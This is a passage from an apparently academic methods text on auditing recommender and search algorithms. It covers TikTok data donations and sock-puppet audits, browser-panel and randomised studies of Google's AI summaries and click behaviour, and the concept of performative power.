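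Researchers add some of the missing information themselves. They look up each video's description, length and popularity on TikTok, and calculate viewing time from the start times of consecutive videos. If one video starts at 20:00:00 and the next at 20:00:12, the person spent 12 seconds on the first. A gap of an hour probably means the person put the phone down, so the method needs a cut-off. Zannettou and colleagues used a statistical model to separate viewing from breaks and set the cut-off at 105 seconds.

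Researchers can't look up videos that have been deleted or made private. Zannettou and colleagues could not get details for about 17% of their videos. The figure was 32% in *SILC* (2026), an engineering study that used 100 donated histories to design a better way of loading videos in advance. The missing videos are unlikely to be typical because TikTok removes videos that break its rules, so a study of harmful content may lose some of the most relevant ones.

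### How engagement changes over time

Zannettou and colleagues recruited 347 TikTok users in early 2022 through Twitter and Facebook advertisements. Their histories contained 9.2 million views from July 2020 to February 2022. The median participant watched about 90 videos a day, which took 27 minutes.

To see how use changed, the team lined up the histories by active day, counting from each person's first. The average number of videos watched daily rose from 107 on the first day to more than 200 after 80 days. Average daily viewing time rose from 29 minutes to more than 50 after 120 days. The share of videos people liked also rose, from 6% to 12% for accounts they didn't follow and from 12% to 18% for accounts they did.

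The share of videos that people watched to the end, however, stayed at around 45%. If TikTok was steadily learning their tastes, one would expect that share to rise. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that predicting who will finish a short video may be hard, or that TikTok may mix in videos people will skip because an uneven supply of good ones keeps them swiping. They also note that people with limited time may become choosier. The viewing histories are consistent with all three explanations.

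The rise in viewing time doesn't prove that the feed draws people in, because the team accepted only histories that covered at least three months. This excluded anyone who had tried TikTok, got bored and left, and use is more likely to have grown among the people who remained. The rise also appeared when the team analysed only the 26% of participants who had 120 active days, so it wasn't caused by lighter users dropping out of the average. But these participants were the most persistent users in a sample that already excluded people who quit early.

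The first day in a donated file may not be the person's first day on TikTok. Participants followed 40 accounts on average on "day one", which suggests that some had used the app before. More importantly, the rising curve compares the same people at two times under one recommender, so it can't show how much they would have watched under a different one.

The records of followed accounts provide more evidence about the algorithm. Over 120 days, the average number of accounts a participant followed grew from 40 to 350, yet these accounts' share of views stayed at about 10%. Zannettou and colleagues infer that TikTok limits how many videos from followed accounts it shows. That is plausible, although the share also depends on how often those accounts post and how often people open the separate feed for followed accounts.

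### How much of a feed follows from earlier actions

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the same donations to estimate how much of a feed reflects what the user did earlier. They took the first 1,000 videos from each of 220 people and labelled each video "exploit" if it built on an interest the person had already shown, or "explore" if it did not.

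A video counted as exploit if it met any of seven conditions, such as that its creator had appeared among the previous 50 videos, or that it shared a hashtag with one of those 50 that the person had liked. If someone likes a video tagged #sourdough and another #sourdough video turns up 30 videos later, the second is an exploit video.

Some matches will occur by chance, because many videos share popular hashtags. To estimate how many, Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled everyone's first videos at random among the participants, then everyone's second videos, and so on, so that the feeds were unrelated to each person's behaviour. About 20% of the videos in the shuffled feeds still counted as exploit, compared with slightly more than half in the real ones. Allowing for chance, the team concluded that TikTok was using people's known interests in 30% to 50% of the first 1,000 videos.

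The lower end of that range is safer, but even that may be too high. Shuffling removes all differences between people's feeds, including those of country and language. Just over half of Zannettou and colleagues' participants lived in Africa and about a third in North or Central America, so some matches in the real feeds may reflect where people lived rather than what they did. Vombatkere and colleagues also ran five bots that followed simple rules, most involving random choices, and 31% of the bots' videos counted as exploit. The share for real users was only about 20 percentage points higher.

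Vombatkere and colleagues then compared the users with the most exploit videos to those with the fewest. The first group had liked 14% of their videos and the second 3%. Videos from followed accounts made up 30% of the first group's feeds and 2% of the second's. The team concluded that liking and following do most to personalise a feed. This reasoning is partly circular, because likes and follows were among the things that could make a later video count as exploit. Someone who likes many videos would tend to have more videos counted as exploit even if TikTok ignored likes.

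A donated history records the order of events. If a person likes a cooking video on Monday and gets ten more on Tuesday, the Tuesday videos can't have caused the like, but that doesn't mean the like caused TikTok to send them. TikTok might have sent them anyway because the person had watched the first video to the end, or because similar users enjoyed them. The file contains only the feed that TikTok served, so researchers can't see what the person would have been shown without the like. They could compare the parts of a history before and after a known change to the algorithm, but the person's tastes and the videos on the platform would have changed too.

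Linking the file to a survey lets researchers study something other than clicks, but it doesn't solve this problem. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) asked 1,590 TikTok users six questions adapted from a Facebook addiction scale, and whether they considered themselves addicted. The researchers classed 27% as highly likely to be addicted. Of those surveyed, 107 then donated usable histories.

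Donors in the highest addiction group watched for an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes in the lowest group. Sessions lasted eight to nine minutes in both groups, but the highest group returned to the app every four or five hours and the lowest every nine. Even so, a model trained on such usage patterns to identify the highest group found fewer than half of its members. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of addiction, which matters for the EU's proceedings against TikTok over addictive design. The study also does not show whether the feed made people compulsive or compulsive people used it more.

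### Who donates, and what weighting can repair

In Yang and colleagues' study, 107 of the 1,590 people surveyed (7%) donated a usable viewing history. Of those surveyed, 430 signed up to donate and 187 submitted a file. The team rejected 48 files because they covered fewer than 90 days and 32 because they were in the wrong format.

Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked more than 900 German Facebook users for their data. About 80% were willing, but only around a third of those succeeded in donating it. People who trusted researchers were more likely to donate, while those who trusted Facebook were less likely to. A sample of donors may therefore contain too many people who are suspicious of the platform.

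Researchers can't learn much about who will be missing from a sample by asking people in advance whether they would donate. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* followed up people who had answered hypothetical questions about donation in 2022. They received a real request nine months later, and the correlation between their answers and their behaviour was only 0.28. Stated willingness was associated with attitudes, while actual donation was more closely linked to demographic traits.

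Zannettou and colleagues aimed their advertisements at Americans, but 52% of their participants lived in Africa, where the researchers suspect the payment was worth more. Slightly more than half of all participants were men. The donors in *SILC*, recruited through posters and social media, were 67% female and 72% North American. Both groups were young but otherwise very different, so differences between their results could also easily come from who took part.

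Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, distinguish between preventing bias through survey design and correcting it afterwards with statistics. Weighting, a common correction, makes each donor from an under-represented group count for more than one person and each donor from an over-represented group count for less.

In Yang and colleagues' study, the highest addiction group made up 27% of the people surveyed but 36% of the donors. Without weights, the donors' average viewing time is about 67 minutes a day. Weighting each addiction group by its share of the survey lowers the average to about 64 minutes.

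This correction is possible because everyone answered the addiction questions before the team asked for data. It assumes that donors in each group watch about as much as non-donors in that group, which nobody can check without the non-donors' files. The assumption looks doubtful for the lowest group, because the 90-day rule excluded people who rarely open the app. Weighting to the survey also can't make the sample represent TikTok users in general, since all 1,590 people came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. According to Bruns (2026), in *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, Ernesto de León raised the wider problem of missing information about people who don't take part at a 2026 conference.

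### Checking the records

Zannettou and colleagues caught 31 attempts by donors to cheat by submitting the same or nearly the same history again under another email address, which would have cost the researchers $571. They found no invented histories. In every donation, at least 70% of the links led to real videos whose details they could retrieve.

Mistakes by the company are harder to spot. All 347 participants' files contained no likes for the same two-month period. They can't all have stopped liking videos at once, so Zannettou and colleagues suspect a fault in TikTok's record-keeping. If the fault had affected only a few people, the researchers might have mistaken it for a real change in behaviour. *Fulfilling data access obligations* lists 14 problems that researchers have met in donation projects, including incomplete data and measures that the platforms don't explain. It attributes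 most of these problems to platforms' failure to comply with the law.

To test the data files that platforms give users, Karnam and colleagues created accounts, recorded a bot watching and liking videos on them in nearly 30 sessions in late 2024, and then requested the accounts' data. TikTok's file matched their log completely for both views and likes. Instagram's file left out every video watched in Reels, the part of the app most like TikTok.

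Karnam and colleagues also collected files from real people and found that TikTok gave them different lengths of viewing history. Among 49 users whose accounts were at least 450 days old, some received about 180 days and others about 455. The length varied even within Germany and within France. A study that treats the first entry in a file as the start of someone's TikTok use could therefore be wrong by years.

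The complete match was found for only one TikTok account, and another team got a different result a few weeks later. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, researchers requested the files of bots they had run on TikTok's website in January and February 2025. The views matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for accounts the researchers had used by hand on the website, whereas likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. TikTok may have changed its website between the two tests. Either way, the missing likes cast doubt on the bot experiment, because TikTok's recommender may never have received them.

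### Rerunning old audits

That experiment was an attempt to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits, mainly Vombatkere and colleagues' study and one by Boeker and Urman from 2022. Scripts ran pairs of new accounts through four sessions of 250 videos each. One account in each pair only watched, while the other also performed an action such as liking videos about food and pets or following five creators per session.

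Boeker and Urman found that following a creator changed the feed most, and that watching a video for longer had about as much influence as liking it. In the 2025 rerun, watching had the strongest effect. The earlier study also found that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference, but in 2025 playing videos four times made the feed much more likely to match the bot's interests.

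The new result is poor evidence that watching has become more important to TikTok's algorithm. TikTok may have changed the algorithm in the three years between the studies, but following accounts would also appear to have little effect if the website never registered the follows. The rerun also corrected a flaw in the earlier designs, in which bots sometimes watched a smaller share of each video they were supposed to like than of the other videos.

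The apparent effect of location also depended heavily on how the team measured similarity, though both measures showed one. When the team measured the share of hashtags two videos had in common, the feeds of bots in different countries looked almost unrelated. When one matching hashtag was enough to count two videos as similar, bots in most countries had feeds about 65% similar, compared with 80% to 90% for pairs of bots in the US.

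One result that seemed to hold up rests on comparing two different measures. About 36% of the videos served to bots with set interests matched those interests, which the team compares with Vombatkere and colleagues' 30% to 50%. Vombatkere and colleagues subtracted the matches expected by chance, but the 36% is a raw count based on very popular hashtags such as "food", "fun" and "cat". A bot with no interests would also have received some of these videos.

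TikTok also banned five bots during the study and 15 afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team had to give up. Bans can't disrupt donated histories in this way, because the viewing has already happened. However, researchers can't rerun a donor's months of viewing without the likes to see what difference they made.

### Steering the feed on purpose

Some audits test how far an account can push TikTok's feed in one direction. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) designed a program to learn by trial and error, over thousands of videos, which actions bring more videos on a chosen topic and with a chosen mood. After each action, the program receives a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher when the next video is closer to the target.

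Processing 1,000 videos would take at least eight hours, and TikTok sometimes stopped the accounts from watching more. Le and colleagues therefore tested a much simpler version that liked a video if a classifier judged it on target and skipped it otherwise. Each run lasted at least 100 videos, then 50 more, all of which the program skipped. The team compared the results with those of a control account that skipped everything.

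The program found about three times as many pet videos as the control and twice as many sports videos. Targeting sad videos on any subject made no noticeable difference. But when the program targeted sad videos about mental health, the account had received twice as many as the control after 125 videos and three times as many by the end. Some of these videos dealt with self-harm and depression.

The test shows that an account can steer TikTok towards distressing videos within a couple of hundred swipes, but it gives only a rough idea of how strong the effect is, because each target had only one run and two accounts that behave identically can get quite different feeds. It also doesn't measure how many people end up with such a feed. Donated histories can measure this better, provided that the people with the most distressing feeds are willing to share them.

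### Accounts with an identical past

To test what a "Not Interested" button does, researchers need several accounts with the same viewing history. On YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their bots the same history by having them watch the same list of videos. This is harder on TikTok because the feed selects each video, and two bots with the same instructions see different videos from the start.

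*When 'For You' Isn't For You* solved this by cloning accounts in the mobile app. The app reports to TikTok which videos a user watches or skips. The researchers recorded these reports for one account and sent equivalent ones on behalf of new accounts, which never played the videos. TikTok's recommender therefore received the same viewing history for every account.

The researchers checked the method with an account that had watched cooking videos, four clones of it and three new accounts. They retrieved the next 200 videos TikTok had queued for each, without sending any signal that might alter the feed. The clones' feeds had about as many cooking videos as the original's and far more than those of the new accounts. Their feeds weren't identical, because TikTok's choices are partly random, but there was no statistically significant difference in how much cooking they contained.

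Cloning lets the researchers directly compare feed controls. In one test, clones of a cooking account each went through 200 more videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure is close to the level for accounts that had never shown any interest in cooking. Because the clones had the same history, the differences of 14.5 and about 26 percentage points are estimates of the causal effects of skipping and "Not Interested" on exposure.

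The team then repeated the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In 10 of the 15 runs, the button reduced unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did, even though the bots watched each video before marking it, which by itself would have suggested interest. The button is hard to find, since users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video.

In the last stage, some clones resumed watching the topic they had rejected, while others kept rejecting it. The team called it a relapse if the first group received significantly more videos on the topic than the second.

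| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

For someone trying to give up gambling, it matters that a feed can fill with betting videos again after a moment of weakness. But the word "relapse" suggests that the old interest still affects what TikTok recommends, and the comparison doesn't test this. Any feed that responds to viewing will show more betting videos to an account that watches them than to one that rejects them. To test whether the old interest made a difference, the team would have needed new accounts that started watching the topic at the same moment.

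Each bot also had only one interest, which it rejected without exception for 200 videos. A real person would probably start watching something else in the meantime, which could push the old topic out of the feed faster. Researchers could make such tests more realistic by giving several bots the same donor's viewing history, with the donor's permission, and then varying what each bot does next.

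## Google Search: browser panels, from partisan news to AI summaries

A donated TikTok history lists nearly everything the app showed someone. Google's activity records are less useful to an auditor because they include the search results a person clicked but not the rest of the page. An auditor can't tell from them whether a conservative reader chose a conservative site from politically mixed results or Google offered little else.

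In a browser panel, people install software that records their browsing and can capture the whole page. Researchers have used such panels to study whether Google steers partisans towards partisan news, and whether the AI-written summaries it introduced in 2024 stop people visiting other websites. A randomised experiment on the summaries, published in 2026, allows a check of how close a panel's estimate came to the causal effect.

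### How a browser panel works

Researchers usually recruit participants through a survey company, as Chen and colleagues did for their YouTube panel, and pay them to keep a browser extension installed for weeks or months. By linking the extension's data to survey answers, researchers can compare, for example, the search results of Republicans and Democrats.

The simplest software records the address of each page and the time of the visit. Researchers use the order of visits to infer how someone reached a page. If a person opens a news article within a minute of a Google results page, for example, they assume the person came from Google. But a list of addresses doesn't show what else was on the page. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* had this problem when it tested labels that rated the reliability of news sites. The labels didn't measurably improve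 what people read, but the researchers could only estimate how often participants had seen one, because they had no record of what participants saw without clicking.

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, used a browser extension that saved copies of participants' Google results pages. According to their 2022 draft, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, the extension saved only the first page of results and ignored private browsing windows. The saved copies include links near the bottom that participants may never have scrolled to, so they slightly overstate exposure.

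As in the YouTube panels, the largest gap is phone use, because the extension ran only in desktop versions of Chrome and Firefox. Some participants also dropped out. In 2020 the team discarded the search records of 182 participants who had been active for less than ten days, a large number compared with the 459 they kept in the draft.

### Partisan news in 2018 and 2020

Robertson and colleagues studied whether Google creates filter bubbles by showing people news that suits their politics. They ran panels during the 2018 and 2020 US election seasons. YouGov recruited the 2018 panel, deliberately including many strong partisans, and PureSpectrum, another survey firm, recruited the 2020 panel. According to Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge*, the published analysis covers 102,114 results pages from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020.

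For each participant, the researchers recorded which news sites Google showed, which ones the participant opened from Google, and which ones they visited by any route. They scored each site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by registered Democrats) to +1 (shared only by registered Republicans).

Search results near the top get the most attention, so the score for a results page gives them more weight. The formula calculates the average score of the first news link, the first two, and so on down the page, then takes the mean of those averages. For example, if a page has three news links that score +0.6, 0 and 0, the running averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the page scores 0.37. If the partisan link is last, the running averages are 0, 0 and 0.2, and the page scores 0.07. An ordinary average would be 0.2 in both cases.

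The table shows how far apart the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat were, using figures from the 2022 draft.

| News sites measured | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Opened from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020, the gap in what people visited equalled the distance on this scale between Fox News and the further-right site Breitbart. The gap in what Google showed them was closer to the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers controlled for people's demographic traits and search terms.

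Unreliable news followed a similar pattern. In 2020, 0.72% of the average participant's results pages contained a link to an unreliable site, while such sites made up 1.86% of the participant's overall engagement. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the first counts results pages and the second counts engagement. It is clearer that engagement with unreliable news was concentrated, with about 12% of participants accounting for 90% of it.

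The method's main strength is that it records exposure and engagement for the same person. The saved pages show that the news sites Google offered Republicans and Democrats were much more similar than the ones they opened from Google, so much of the difference must come from what people picked. With only a list of visits, an auditor might attribute that difference to the ranking. The scores for visits don't weight by rank, so subtracting one row of the table from another doesn't give an exact share. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, a follow-up, points to one way this happens, which is that people type the name of a site they already want to visit.

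These findings are good evidence that Google did little to tailor news to people's party in those years, but they don't show that its ranking had little influence. If Google put the same newspaper first for everybody, the partisan gap in exposure would be zero, and the newspaper could still gain millions of readers. A panel records only the ranking people saw and what they did with it. To learn what they would have done with a different ranking, researchers have to change it, for instance by reordering the results at random.

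*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) used another panel to measure how politically mixed each news site's visitors were. It placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10. The average variance was 3.59 among visitors who arrived through Google and 2.92 among those who came by other routes. The study treats the other routes as representing an internet without Google, but the comparison doesn't show what would happen if Google vanished, because people who relied on it would have to find news elsewhere, and nobody knows where they would go.

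Researchers can add random assignment to a panel. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, two groups of Americans judged whether recent news articles were true. One group had to search Google first, while a browser plug-in recorded the top ten results and the pages they visited. Searching could make false articles seem more believable. This is an effect on beliefs, but the study compared searching with not searching, rather than one ranking with another.

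### Pew's panel and the AI summaries

Google's results page has changed a lot since 2020. In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model that often appear above the links. Publishers complained that people were reading the summaries instead of visiting the sites the information came from.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. These adults belonged to a standing panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits from postal addresses so that members resemble the population. The records contained 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

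People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. This measure of session endings is crude, because anyone who left the browser for five seconds counted as having ended the session.

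Pew's software recorded the addresses of the pages people visited but not what the pages showed. To find out which searches had produced a summary, the researchers ran all of them again in April. Google might have shown a summary in March but not in April, or the reverse, which would put the search in the wrong group. The links may have changed too. If searches were misclassified at random, the two groups would look more alike than they were, so these errors are more likely to have hidden part of the gap than to have created it.

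### Different searches, different clicks

The two groups of pages also came from different kinds of search. Google produced a summary for 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of those with ten words or more, and 60% of those that began with a question word such as "who" or "why". Someone who types "facebook" wants to open the site, while someone who asks when the next full moon is may find the date on the results page with or without an AI summary.

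This could produce a gap even if summaries had no effect at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people click a result after 5% of questions and 16% of other searches, whether or not they see a summary. Google adds summaries to 60% of questions and 10% of other searches. If people ask 1,000 questions and make 4,000 other searches, the click rates are

with a summary: (600 × 5% + 400 × 16%) / 1,000 = 9.4%

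without a summary: (400 × 5% + 3,600 × 16%) / 4,000 = 14.9%

That looks much like Pew's result, but here the summaries have changed nobody's behaviour.

The Pew team tested for this in a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). Their statistical model allowed for the length of each search, whether it was a question, whether it contained a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary appeared, though the gap narrowed as searches got longer. Questions mattered far less than in the invented example, lowering the odds of a click by only about 14% when no summary appeared.

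The model can't adjust for unmeasured factors, and Chapekis and colleagues say their data don't support causal claims. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google says it adds a summary where it expects one to be useful and is confident of its quality, but it doesn't publish the criteria. "How old is the Pope" and "how good is the Pixel" have the same length and form, but only the first can be answered with a single number. If Google tends to add summaries to searches that a short answer can settle, people would click less after those searches even without the summaries.

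*Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (Cohen and Davies, 2026), a competition-law article, cites an earlier Pew report on the same browsing records as evidence that AI Overviews have steadily reduced traffic to publishers. The records cover only one month, so they can't show a steady reduction.

### Google's reply

In *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*, Google told Search Engine Journal that Pew had used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset that is not representative of Search traffic". The article also raises the objection about repeating the searches in April, and quotes a former Bing employee who considered 66,000 searches far too few compared with the hundreds of billions Google handles each month. This last complaint is mistaken, because a survey's precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the share of the population it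 covers. A better objection is that the searches came from only a few hundred people, whose habits differ widely.

Two weeks after Pew published its findings, the head of Google Search, Liz Reid, gave a fuller answer in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025). She wrote that total clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning those where the person doesn't quickly come back. She gave no figures for either claim.

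Even if both are correct, they don't contradict Pew. Reid says people now search more. If they make 25% more searches and click 20% less often after each one, the total number of clicks stays the same, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Like Pew's comparison, a comparison with last year doesn't show what would have happened without the summaries, when clicks might have risen.

Some commercial data point the other way. Whole Whale's *Google’s Gaslighting*, a marketing blog post, reports an analysis by the software company Semrush of the same search terms before and after Google began showing AI summaries for them. The share of searches with no click fell slightly, from 38.1% to 36.2%. Comparing the same terms removes most of the difference between kinds of search, but it doesn't account for other changes over that period, and the post gives too little detail to judge how large those were.

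### Hiding the summaries at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem by randomly assigning participants to three groups. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific whose main browser was Chrome on a desktop computer. Everyone installed the same extension for two weeks. For 396 people, it only recorded their searches. For another 374, it also removed AI summaries before they appeared and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 got Google's AI Mode, which replaces the results page with a chatbot.

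The extension still detected which searches would have produced a summary, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without one. People who saw the summary clicked through to an average of 0.38 outside websites per search, and people who didn't see it clicked through to 0.61, so the summaries reduced clicks by about 38%. They also raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%.

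When Google had no summary to show, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66), as expected if the groups were alike and the extension had no other effect on their behaviour. More than 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change to the page or weren't sure, so few can have clicked more because they guessed the study's purpose.

The experiment also shows how misleading Pew's method would have been for these participants. Pew compared searches that showed a summary with searches that didn't. The table gives the same comparison for participants who saw Google as usual, next to the randomised one.

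| Comparison | Click rate with summary | Click rate without | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, different searches | 8% | 15% | −47% |
| Agarwal and Sen, different searches | 28% | 50% | −44% |
| Agarwal and Sen, same kind of search, summary hidden at random | 28% | 46% | −39% |

The kind of search accounts for only 4 of the 22 percentage points in the middle row, and the summaries account for the other 18. Pew's figure also falls to 40% if one includes clicks on sources inside the summary, which occurred in 1% of visits, as Agarwal and Sen did. So Pew's gap was a good estimate of the effect, although nobody could have known that from the panel alone.

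The match may be partly luck, because the studies took place ten months apart and by 2026 summaries appeared in 42% of the searches in the experiment, up from 18% in Pew's data. Click rates were much lower in the Pew study, probably because Pew counted a click only if the next address visited matched a link found when the search was repeated in April, while Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks as they happened.

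Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the very top of the page. Hiding these summaries raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search and nearly doubled clicks on the first ordinary result. Hiding summaries lower down made no difference. But Google chooses where to put each summary, so the two groups of searches may differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't prove that moving a summary down would restore the clicks.

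In June 2026 Agarwal and Sen revised their paper, and their estimate of the reduction rose slightly to 39.8%. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* describes what the revision added. After the first two weeks, the researchers changed people's assignments, and clicks fell among those who now saw summaries and rose among those who no longer did. The losses came from searches for information. The researchers found no measurable change in searches for a particular site or for something to buy, though they had fewer of these to study.

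The revision also tests a claim that Reid has repeated since her 2025 post. In an interview covered by Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, she said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, gets a fact and leaves. If so, most of the extra clicks people make when the summaries are hidden should be bounces. But about 40% of clicks led back to the results page both with and without summaries. If every extra click had been a bounce, the share without summaries would have been about 60%. The summaries may remove slightly more bounces than other clicks, but the experiment is hard to reconcile with Reid's claim that the lost clicks are mostly bounces.

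Google's claim that summaries lead people to search more is easier to defend. Agarwal and Sen report no effect on the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. People who saw summaries made about 98 searches in two weeks, five more than people who didn't, with a margin of error from about 12 fewer to 22 more. Two weeks is also a short time to change a habit. Across all searches, including those without a summary, people who saw Google as usual clicked 0.52 times per search, compared with 0.64 for people with the summaries hidden. Searches would have to increase substantially to make up for the lost clicks.

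The two groups were equally satisfied with Google and found it equally easy to get information. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visitors from publishers without measurably helping users. But the survey asked for general ratings after two weeks, and a person who saves ten seconds on a few dozen searches might not rate Google higher.

### Effects on particular websites

Instead of using an extension to follow one group of users across the web, other researchers have compared a single website's traffic before and after Google introduced the summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in languages that the change presumably hadn't affected, and found that the summaries reduced traffic. This design needs no volunteers and covers phones as well as computers. But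 anything else that affected only English readers at the time, such as the spread of chatbots, would look like an effect of the summaries.

Reddit seems to have gained from Google's AI search at first. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) found that it increased engagement on Reddit, especially in communities where people share experiences, and that the increase held steady from April to July 2025. Reddit is among the sites that the AI summaries cite most often, and a short summary can't replace a long discussion of people's experiences. The gain shrank after Google launched AI Mode in August 2025. The study attributes this mainly to the new interface, which gives more detail without sending users to Reddit.

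The effect of AI answers on reading also depends on how reading is measured. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), 37,561 readers searched a news archive, and some saw, above the ordinary results, an AI answer with links to up to five articles. Their total consumption rose from 1.36 to 2.48 units per person. But this measure includes AI answers as well as articles, so it could rise even if people opened fewer articles.

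Agarwal and Sen sent some participants to AI Mode, where they clicked on 0.36 outside websites per search, compared with 0.52 for participants who saw Google as usual. Many of the AI Mode group quit the study, and some installed other extensions to get the old results page back. Those who stayed probably minded the chatbot less and may have been readier to accept its answers without clicking, which would exaggerate the drop in clicks. But the researchers counted each conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, which would understate the drop.

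## Google and Bing: rearranging search results at random

Agarwal and Sen removed one element of Google's results page but kept the links in the same order. That order matters to every website that depends on Google for visitors, and to competition authorities, which have accused Google of placing its own services above those of rivals. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) examined how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging its page. The study used a browser extension that reordered search results at random for volunteers.

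The experiment estimates performative power, a quantity that Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) defined two years earlier in a paper of that name.

### The largest change a platform could cause

Performative power is the largest average change in users' behaviour that a platform could cause by choosing among a given set of actions:

P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

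U is the set of users, |U| is their number, and the sum runs over every user u. F is the set of actions the platform could take, such as different ways of ranking. z(u) is what user u does under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the platform took action f. dist measures how far apart the two are, which is the size of the difference when behaviour is a single number. E is the average over chance, since the same person may click a link on one occasion and ignore it on another.

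The bracketed term is the absolute value of the causal effect Y(1) − Y(0). The formula averages this value over all users for each action, then picks the action with the largest average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search engine lists a shoe shop first in its results. Half the users are in a hurry and click on the shop 60% of the time. The other half are wary of the top link because they think it is an advertisement, and click on it 20% of the time. The company could move the shop to second place or to the second page.

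| Position of the shop | Hurried users | Wary users | Average click rate | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (current) | 60% | 20% | 40% | |
| Second place | 30% | 30% | 30% | (30 + 10)/2 = 20 points |
| Second page | 10% | 10% | 10% | (50 + 10)/2 = 30 points |

The company's performative power over clicks on this shop is 30 percentage points. If a law stopped it from moving shops off the first page, F would contain only the move to second place, and its performative power would drop to 20 points. That move lowers the average click rate by only 10 points, because the wary users' gain offsets part of the hurried users' loss. But it changes people's behaviour by 20 points on average, so the formula ignores the sign of each change to keep gains and losses from cancelling out.

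Hardt and colleagues proposed performative power with competition law in mind. Economists often judge a firm's power by its market share or by how far it can raise prices above costs. Neither works well for a search engine, because people use it for free and its competitors are hard to identify. Measuring performative power requires neither prices nor a list of competitors. Even if a regulator overlooks a rival service, the rival's influence still shows up in how users respond. In a simple theoretical model, they found that a firm's performative power can fall to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes, and that a monopolist has the most when it can tailor its decisions to each person.

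They also derived an estimate from a 2015 study of search advertising, in which Narayanan and Kalyanam compared adverts that narrowly won the first slot with adverts that narrowly missed it. The first slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per display than the second, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's rate of 0.023. The study covered only adverts, and nobody outside the companies had published a comparable experiment on the ordinary links.

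### Seven versions of the same page

The extension, called Powermeter, ran in Chrome. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, it hid the page before the results loaded, chose an arrangement at random, moved or hid the relevant elements and then revealed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for people to notice.

Google's results page had seven possible arrangements. One left the page as it was. Three swapped a pair of ordinary links: the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third. Of the other three, one hid the Shopping box (a panel of products above or beside the links), one hid both the box and the adverts at the top, and one hid both and swapped the first two links. On Bing, which few participants used, the team tested only the swap of the first two links.

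Powermeter randomly chose an arrangement for each new search instead of assigning each person to one version. The same people therefore saw both altered and normal pages, which matters in a small study, where one unusual person could otherwise skew a comparison between two groups. If someone reloaded a page or repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement so the links didn't move.

Participants knew they were in an experiment on search engines. The team contacted people it trusted, in person or by email, and sent them to a website that explained the purpose. It kept the extension unlisted in Chrome's store so that nobody would install it without this information. Participants didn't know which searches Powermeter had altered, and feedback from a trial run gave no sign that people noticed the changes. The team also discarded each person's first four days of clicks, when they might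 still have been thinking about being observed.

Powermeter recorded the position and type of each link people clicked, along with a few facts about the page, such as whether it had adverts. Unlike the browser panels in the previous section, it didn't store what people searched for or which sites they visited. This protects participants' privacy, but the researchers can't check whether position matters more in searches for news than for shoes.

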